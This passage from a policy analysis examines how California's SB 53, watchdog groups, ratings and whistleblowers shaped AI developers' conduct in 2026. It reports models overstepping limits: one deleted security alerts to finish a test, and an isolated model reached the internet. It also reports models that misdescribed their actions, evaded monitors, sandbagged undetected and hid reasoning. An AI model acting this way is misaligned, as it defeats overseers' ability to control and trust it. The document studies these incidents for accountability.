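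Google's case took more investigation. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update materially increases performance, so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations.

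A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, though this is only an inference. The public might never have heard about the extra evaluations if nobody had asked.

Unfortunately, this method is hardest on companies that make precise promises. The Midas Project could catch xAI because xAI had published a number. If xAI had promised only to take honesty into account, the group would have had nothing to check. Other companies' lawyers can conclude that vague promises are safer.

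### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. On 5 February, Fortune (2026) reported the rating and OpenAI's description of its safeguards, and explained that the framework required some safeguards before release. Within days, the Midas Project objected that OpenAI had left out some of the required safeguards.

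A model that is good at hacking might help a criminal break into a bank, or it might do something harmful that nobody asked for. The cyber safeguards listed in the system card dealt mainly with criminals. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked suspicious accounts and made frequent users of the riskiest functions verify their identity.

The Midas Project argued that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers or sabotaged safety research. The group told Nolan that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

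OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had intended the extra safeguards only for models that were both dangerous at hacking and able to work on their own for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it released with the model. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that kind of autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests.

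Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which helped draft SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous. Neither did Mowshowitz or Steven Adler, another independent writer on AI safety. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's safety report partly supports the critics. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". According to Gallagher, it acknowledged only on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI also wrote that the model's results in simulated hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". That is somewhat at odds with a defence based on a lack of autonomy, although a model can improve without reaching the level that triggers extra safeguards.

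In one of those exercises, the model set off too many alarms to finish the task. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and finished the task. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage might weaken safety arguments that rely on what a model is unable to do.

The Midas Project therefore had a reasonable case, though a court might have accepted OpenAI's reading. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced any investigation involving this model.

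The complaint did get OpenAI to say it was "confident in our compliance". SB 53 bans misleading statements, so a reporter who asks a company about compliance can get it to commit to an answer that carries some legal risk.

### The complaint about missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For all except manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasing danger.

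OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the three system cards gave a tier for any of the risks. The Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston founded, counted the omissions as at least three violations.

It isn't clear that OpenAI broke its rules, because the framework's wording is ambiguous. On deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI wrote, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", which sounds unconditional. But it also wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of its loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially".

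The framework also commits OpenAI to recording the results of its risk assessments in a transparency report, and to publishing "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting". It never expressly promises to publish the tiers. The Midas Project could argue that a tier is the kind of result that belongs in a transparency report. OpenAI could reply that it had reviewed the tiers internally, or that using them wasn't practicable.

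OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation of our approach" to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted regulatory requirements. It did not explain why the tiers were missing.

The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks, because a careful reader can infer what was left out. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under the Preparedness Framework because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That ability is very close to the newer framework's description of Tier 3.

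Loss of control is different because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no rating for it. A Tier 2 model can, among other things, reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors in certain tests. The card contains much evidence about misbehaviour, but without a tier, OpenAI didn't have to decide whether evading monitors sometimes was enough to meet the Tier 2 standard for reliable evasion.

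No official seems to have responded publicly to the September complaint. The attorney general's November lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies, but that case arose from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI didn't add the tiers in the weeks after the complaint, though it recorded four changes to the Astra card in late September, including a corrected medical benchmark and an appendix about a new product.

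OpenAI had already begun to revise the Preparedness Framework. In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the rewrite came after Astra neared the critical threshold for hacking, and that new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing required. In July, Calvin and Johnston had told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the attack seemed to have reached that threshold already. Their comments may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but in the Astra card, OpenAI attributes its stricter controls to the attack and to its own assessment of the model.

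### How one finding travelled

Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI monitors that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI reported in the system card that this monitoring had become harder, because Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote and less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol in its other tests.

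The finding was fifth on OpenAI's list of the seven most important things to know about the launch. The same month, the summary of InfoQ's trade-press article *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) mentioned a "substantial decline" in how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but the headline did not.

It is hard to find a decision that this coverage changed. OpenAI released Astra on the day it published the card, so outside readers could not influence the release. By then OpenAI had decided to monitor Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools, which takes significant computing power. On 9 September OpenAI rewrote the card's section on models that reason about how they are graded or monitored, and it also added a warning that observing no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable. It is unclear from the change log whether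 outside criticism prompted either revision.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was less honest about its actions and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, attributes the concerns to OpenAI's internal tests. The press told the public about the decision but doesn't seem to have caused it.

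The general problem reached a court because the attorney general's complaint cites OpenAI's later research on supervision, the Associated Press reported. But that research was separate from the Astra card, so there is little reason to credit coverage of the card.

### Ranking the developers

Ratings can correct the bias against precise promises, because they judge the promises themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company with a vague framework loses points even if it never breaks its word. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. (Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to work out their rules, which may explain some of the low scores.)

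Two better-known ratings cover more than the frameworks. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives developers letter grades. Gray Swan's tracker tests the models directly.

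| Rating | What it judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, December 2025 | What companies promise | 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | What companies disclose | Average of about 40 out of 100 |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Companies' safety practices overall | No grade above C+ |
| Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 | How models behave in tests | Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% |

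The transparency index provides the best evidence that companies respond to ratings. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, largely because companies released new information while the researchers were preparing the second edition. On average, each company disclosed something new on about 17 of the 100 indicators.

The improvement didn't last, and the average had fallen to about 40 by the end of 2025. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies such as xAI, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The index also measures openness rather than safety, so a company with poor safeguards could score well by describing them candidly.

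Ratings go out of date quickly too. Two months after Anthropic came first for its framework, it dropped its commitment to pause.

### Weaknesses of the watchdogs

Journalists have to choose what to report, and bad news attracts readers. InfoQ's summary mentioned Astra's hacking ability and the decline in monitoring, the two most worrying of OpenAI's seven points. The other five described improvements or new precautions. For instance, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as it flagged Astra's predecessor. InfoQ's choice is defensible because OpenAI also had reason to fill its list with good news. In February, Fortune changed its headline on the day of publication to make clear that OpenAI disputed the Midas Project's allegation.

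Few people can judge a system card, and developers want to hire them. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists 18 writers and advisers. Besides the two who moved to Anthropic and California's emergency office, one has joined OpenAI and two have gone to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. These moves spread knowledge, but an expert who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to criticize it gently.

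Watchdogs also struggle to earn money from their findings, because anyone can use a finding for free once it is published. They mostly depend on donors, and a few foundations provide much of the money in this field. Those funders may have ties to developers. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and helped design its original safety policy.

Companies can also put pressure on their critics. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, two groups that had criticized its plan to restructure as a for-profit company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Encode's Nathan Calvin said a sheriff came to his home with a demand for his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted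 everything his group had written to journalists, lawmakers, former employees and other advocacy groups.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal dispute with Elon Musk. He said that Encode had sided with Musk and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had ties to competitors. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Calvin and Johnston both said Musk did not fund them.

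Kwon's explanation would justify asking about Musk's money, but it is harder to see why OpenAI also needed Calvin's messages to lawmakers about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, agreed that Musk was out to get the company but wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Both groups criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex a few months after the subpoenas, so they weren't silenced. But answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time, which a non-profit can spare much less easily than OpenAI can. The demand for correspondence may also deter sources, because a former employee thinking of writing to the Midas Project now has to consider that OpenAI might demand to read the message.

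## How do employees use and enforce disclosures?

Employees can compare a company's documents with what it does, whereas outsiders mostly compare one document with another. The Midas Project, for example, could see that OpenAI's system cards gave no risk tiers, but it couldn't tell whether OpenAI had determined the tiers without publishing them. Some of OpenAI's safety staff presumably knew.

Suppose a safety framework promises constant monitoring of AI agents during dangerous tests, and an engineer knows that nobody has watched them at weekends since March. She could:

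- object when a draft system card describes the monitoring as constant;
- quote the framework to a manager who wants to run another test this Saturday;
- refuse to sign off on the card;
- report the company to the attorney general;
- tell a journalist, or post about it online;
- resign.

Since SB 53 made a developer's safety framework binding, the company's lawyers have had a reason to support an employee who wants the company to follow it. She may also care what other researchers think of a model card with her name on it, as the surgeons in Kolstad's study seemed to care about their scores.

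These arguments happen in private, and when an objection succeeds, the public sees only an accurate system card. There seems to be no public example from 2026 of an employee winning such an argument by citing a framework. The best evidence that a duty to disclose can strengthen the position of safety staff comes from an older kind of law.

### What security officers gained from breach laws

In 2003 California became the first American state to make companies tell people when their personal data had leaked, and other states followed. A law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, later studied how these laws affected companies. It reviewed the literature and interviewed several chief information security officers, or people in equivalent jobs, from various industries, according to TRUST's *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007). (TRUST, a research centre, helped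 pay for the study.)

In a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (2007), security officers reported that the duty to report breaches had "empowered" them to introduce access controls, auditing and encryption. Departments also cooperated more, because a company can't report a breach unless someone is tracking who has access to the data. News of breaches at other companies helped the officers keep their colleagues alert.

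Before the breach notification law, a security officer who wanted encryption had to argue that a theft was possible and might be expensive. Once the law passed, she could add that the company would have to write to every affected customer. A head of safety at an AI developer could make a similar case for a more secure sandbox.

But "several" interviews can't show how common the experience was, and security officers had reason to think well of a law that raised their standing. They could also feel empowered without getting a bigger budget, though they presumably got some money for encryption. The study didn't compare these companies with companies that had no such duty, and other laws may have pushed companies in the same direction. Burstein, Mulligan and Thaw, in *Chief Security Officer Study*, call the set of laws that could affect security investment "vast" and include in it rules on internal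 controls and on privacy in particular industries.

A stronger security department doesn't prove that customers were safer. TRUST's *Do Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2009) found that the laws had clearly made people more aware of the danger and exposed poor security, but that their other effects were unclear.

An AI safety team also has less leverage over its managers than a data security team does. Data breach letters go to customers, while SB 53's incident reports are confidential and cover few incidents. The safety team's better argument is probably that the company will have to disclose a bad test result, at least in summary, when it releases the model.

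### Whom SB 53 protects

An employee who loses an internal argument may want to go to the authorities. California already protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations of the law. SB 53 made it a violation for a company to break its own framework, hide a critical safety incident or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so any employee can now report these with the same protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as SB 53's main success.

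The protection therefore depends partly on what the company has published. If the company promised constant monitoring in its framework, the engineer can report the unwatched weekends as a violation, but if it promised only "appropriate" monitoring, she may have nothing unlawful to report.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. They must be *covered employees*, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

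| Who makes the report | The company broke SB 53 | The company broke no law, but there is a catastrophic danger |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Generally not protected | Not protected |

Nobody yet knows how many people count as covered employees. As LawAI explains, the whistleblower chapter treats theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes loss of property, so covered employees could include everyone who works on information security. A court might instead limit the term to the safety team, or to the members who work on catastrophic risks.

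A covered employee can report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The Office of Emergency Services isn't on the list, although it receives the companies' own incident reports. Telling the press isn't expressly protected even if the danger is imminent.

LawAI also points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. Bonta's public nuisance claim against OpenAI may offer one way around this gap.

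Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. This makes it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't informed.

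The channel has weaknesses, though. SB 53 doesn't expressly prohibit a company from trying to find out who wrote a report, and in a team of eight the details may reveal the writer. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. Someone who was sincerely worried but had thin evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them.

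Suppose a company fires a safety researcher two weeks after she reports it to the attorney general. If she sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her firing. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can grant her temporary relief while the case continues, must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues, and can make the company pay her lawyers if she wins. According to LawAI, the state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, one-hundredth of the maximum for violating a framework, so a company would have more to fear from the researcher's lawsuit.

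From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor an annual anonymized, aggregated summary of the covered employees' reports he has reviewed. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. Few reports could mean either that staff have few serious worries or that they are afraid to report them.

### What legislators cut from the bill

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the bill passed, narrowed the protection to employees in safety roles. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of contractors among the late changes.

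Contractors often outnumber employees at AI companies, and LawAI notes that developers often use them to probe models for dangerous behaviour. The San Francisco Public Press found that comparable federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors, as well as reports of any safety hazard. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, both backed an early draft of the law but were disappointed by the final version. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would do enough damage to qualify.

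She has a point, because a danger to 50 people falls just short of the threshold and nobody can estimate AI casualties that precisely. LawAI also worries that this uncertainty will discourage reports. It contrasts the threshold with New York's general whistleblower law, which can cover a danger to one person. So although New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own, staff there may have better protection than staff in California.

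However, SB 53 also protects employees who report before harm has occurred, so the San Francisco Public Press goes too far when it says the law protects them only afterward. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, but the whistleblower chapter uses that definition only to determine who is a covered employee. A covered employee may report a *danger*, and any employee may report a broken promise even if it has hurt nobody.

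Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the final text by telling the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. Encode also took seriously the developers' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private".

The worry about trade secrets seems overstated, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and people inside the company, not leaks to the press. A more plausible worry is that protecting a larger group would produce more weak complaints, each of which takes time to investigate. But the attorney general can ignore weak complaints, and without protection for contractors, may never hear about a danger that only a contractor noticed.

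The governor's experts were less definite about covering contractors than some critics suggest. The San Francisco Public Press says their 2025 report recommended protecting contractors. But in the passages that the AI Whistleblower Initiative quotes, the experts are more cautious, calling contractors "a central question" and describing broader coverage as a trade-off.

California's recommendations of November 2026 would extend protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A company can't fire former employees, but it can sue them or threaten to take away their shares. Protecting more people wouldn't by itself protect those who speak to the public, as most of the best-known insiders have done.

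### Warnings from inside the companies in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that colleagues who sounded measured in the press were privately afraid.

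Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising advanced models, said that more senior employees were generally more worried (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this support from current staff set the case apart from earlier resignations.

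Mandated disclosure doesn't seem to have prompted any of this. In the posts quoted in The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon objects to the race itself, and a company can race while keeping every promise it has published. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its framework or misleading anyone. He mentions the Hugging Face attack as a warning that had made agreements between American developers more likely, but that attack didn't come to light through SB 53.

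SB 53's whistleblower rules would have been little use to the Anthropic researcher who resigned. As a pretraining researcher, he may not have been a covered employee, and he took his warning to the public rather than to officials. The warning still had consequences. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and Governor Newsom ordered his review of California's rules the same month.

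Other departures are even harder to connect with the law. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left in February and wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore complained in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma gave no specifics. Without them, nobody could check his letter against a framework. An OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

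In March Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics and hardware, resigned over the company's deal with the Pentagon. She objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to weapons that kill without human authorization. SB 53 would probably not have covered her complaint, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

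El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* lists 12 departures from OpenAI and Anthropic that came with public criticism, including Kalinowski's. The list starts with the OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic in 2021. Nine of the 12 departures happened before SB 53 took effect, so researchers didn't need a disclosure law to resign in protest.

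Far more employees spoke up without leaving. By the end of July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that urged the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. The petition is weak evidence of dissent, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

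The employees who spoke to Axios took more of a risk. Citing more than two dozen sources, Axios reported on 24 November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house, and some wanted to stop training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

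OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

SB 53 doesn't require a public report on models that stay in-house. Axios's readers learned about models that deceive their monitors from employees, who apparently had no protection from SB 53 when they talked. Outsiders can't judge from the Axios report how serious the problem is, because the sources are anonymous and the tests are unpublished. But officials could compare the report with the companies' confidential summaries of risk from internal use. If a summary didn't mention this deception, officials would have good reason to ask why.

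Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". But SB 53 might not protect an employee who responded by reporting to members of Congress. The law protects reports to a "federal authority", and LawAI thinks that term may not include them.

### What keeps employees quiet

William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, told a Senate committee that year that the company had asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI or reveal the agreement itself, and that anyone who refused lost all their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign so that he could speak freely. SB 53 now bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the attorney general, but the San Francisco Public Press points out that the law doesn't mention the loss of equity.

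Suppose an Anthropic researcher owns $5 million of shares and is due to receive another $5 million if she stays. If reporting a problem lowered the share price by 0.41 percent, the average fall in the mining study, the shares she owns would lose about $20,500. If reporting also created a 5 percent chance that she would be fired before receiving the rest, the expected loss from that risk would be $250,000. She should therefore worry much more about losing her job than about the share price, and protection against retaliation can reduce that worry.

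She may also worry about finding another job, since only a handful of companies train frontier models. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired after she protested a colleague's dismissal, said she had been terrified of never working in technology again. So far the AI whistleblowers who testified to Congress have continued their careers, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but some who exposed other practices at Meta were unemployed for years.

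Employees with no financial reason to keep quiet can still do so out of loyalty. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build the technology first. Someone who believes this may hesitate to report a broken promise, because a scandal at Anthropic could help a less careful rival. They may also decide they can do more good by staying and arguing. That could well be right, since a researcher who resigns can no longer see whether the monitoring is on, and the company may replace her with someone less worried.

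In the invented example of a developer that could save $20 million by cutting its safety work short, employees who recognised a problem had a 25 percent chance of acting on it. If pay, fear and loyalty reduced that chance to 5 percent, the expected cost of cutting the work short would fall from $22.98 million to $17.22 million, which is less than the developer would save.

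## Has developers' conduct changed, or only their documents?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although xAI's safety framework committed it to sharing test results. At the time, the company risked little more than bad press. Since January 2026, a large developer that does not publish the required report has also risked a fine of up to $1 million.

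SB 53 could therefore fairly quickly change what companies publish, but it is much harder to tell whether the law has changed how they train, test and release models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published a month after the law took effect, said it was too early to assess the effect of such laws in detail. By December more evidence was available, though much of it came from the companies themselves.

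### What changed on paper

| What outsiders can check | Before 2026 | During 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a framework exists | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all had one | OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second one, written for the law |
| Whether a report comes with each release | xAI released Grok 4 without one | OpenAI published system cards for its major models; Google relied on older evaluations for its Deep Think update |
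| How specific the thresholds are | No company scored 25% on stating how much risk it would accept | OpenAI defined risk tiers but didn't publish its models' tiers |
| Whether outsiders test the models | OpenAI worked with American and British government testers | Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex; the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra |

SB 53 is not the reason the leading developers have frameworks. Twelve companies, including these five, published one after voluntarily committing to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but six others that made the same commitment did not.

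The law could still make the frameworks more specific, and they had plenty of room to improve. In the 2025 assessment, Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. A company that copied the best provision any rival had on each point would have scored 54. Google DeepMind lost marks for wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", while Meta gained some for describing how particular catastrophes might unfold. The researchers kept their scoring method fixed so that they could compare later frameworks with these. Repeating the assessment would be the best test of whether companies make clearer promises once they are bound by them.

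OpenAI's legal framework isn't an encouraging sign. In it, OpenAI wrote only that it "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts. The company has used outside testers for several of its models, but it could stop without violating that provision.

SB 53 has probably helped most with changes to frameworks. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Under SB 53, a company can still remove a threshold from its framework, but it has to disclose the change and give a reason. OpenAI has promised to keep a public log of such changes.

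European rules may affect outside testing more than California's do. SB 53 only requires large developers to state how far outsiders took part in testing. According to METR, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, and the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety section. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way.

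### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI's clearest changes in conduct came after its models attacked Hugging Face. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company described several:

- It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let each kind of work resume only after checking it.
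- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
- It held back its largest planned training run of this kind. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.
- It extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Before, it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

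These measures took OpenAI time and computing power, so they are more than new paperwork. An incident on 20 September also gives some idea of whether the monitoring worked. A research model that was supposed to be offline used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In the July incident, OpenAI learned only days later, from the victim, that it had lost control.

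But staff took about two and a half hours to stop the September training run. In August OpenAI had written that it expected its teams to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. They seem to have missed that target by a wide margin, unless this alert had a lower priority. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

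OpenAI said it made the August changes because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. It did not cite SB 53. By July, the law had been in force for more than six months, during which OpenAI had to send California summaries of the risks from models it used in-house. That requirement evidently hadn't led it to isolate those models well enough.

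OpenAI's voluntary policy probably did change its conduct. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It also paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and promised to ask government agencies and independent organizations to test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This is how a safety framework is supposed to work, although a recent cyberattack had given OpenAI an unusually strong reason to follow its own.

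Its developer's more careful conduct didn't make Astra better behaved in every respect. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to make unauthorized attacks, in simulations, on software that other programs depend on.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model continued a task without asking permission, or described its actions inaccurately.

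Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to give up when a task got hard, but that a more persistent model may also be more likely to work around a restriction.

This is the strongest example from 2026 of a developer giving up something valuable for safety. It's hard to say what caused it, because so much happened in the weeks before.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
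|---|---|
| Early September | Reuters reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
| 12–13 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes slowing AI development; OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk support the idea |
| 14 September | Fortune reports the Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers |
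| 16 September | OpenAI starts publishing reports on misbehaving models |
| 20 September | The research model gets onto the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |

California's attorney general also opened his investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI that month.

SB 53 didn't prohibit the release. It would have required a transparency report, though, and OpenAI would have had to summarize its assessment of a model that was more deceptive than the last one while the attorney general was investigating the company. That may have made releasing it less attractive. (OpenAI was already publishing long system cards before the law, so it might have expected the same embarrassment anyway.)

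Rivals may have mattered too. A developer that delays a model falls less far behind if its competitors are likely to slow down as well, and two of them had just said they wanted to. But none had made a binding promise to slow down, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for continuing to move quickly.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its standards, and that since the Hugging Face attack it has introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable. OpenAI published this two days after California sued it, so it had a strong reason to present itself as careful. Still, its explanation fits what it did in August. The attack and the test results seem to have been the main causes, and the threat of legal trouble probably contributed. There is no direct evidence that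 mandated disclosure made the difference.

OpenAI's next Astra model, GPT-6.2, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. That is consistent with the delay having helped, but outsiders can't compare it with GPT-6.1 Astra because they never got to test that model.

### Why two companies published their incidents

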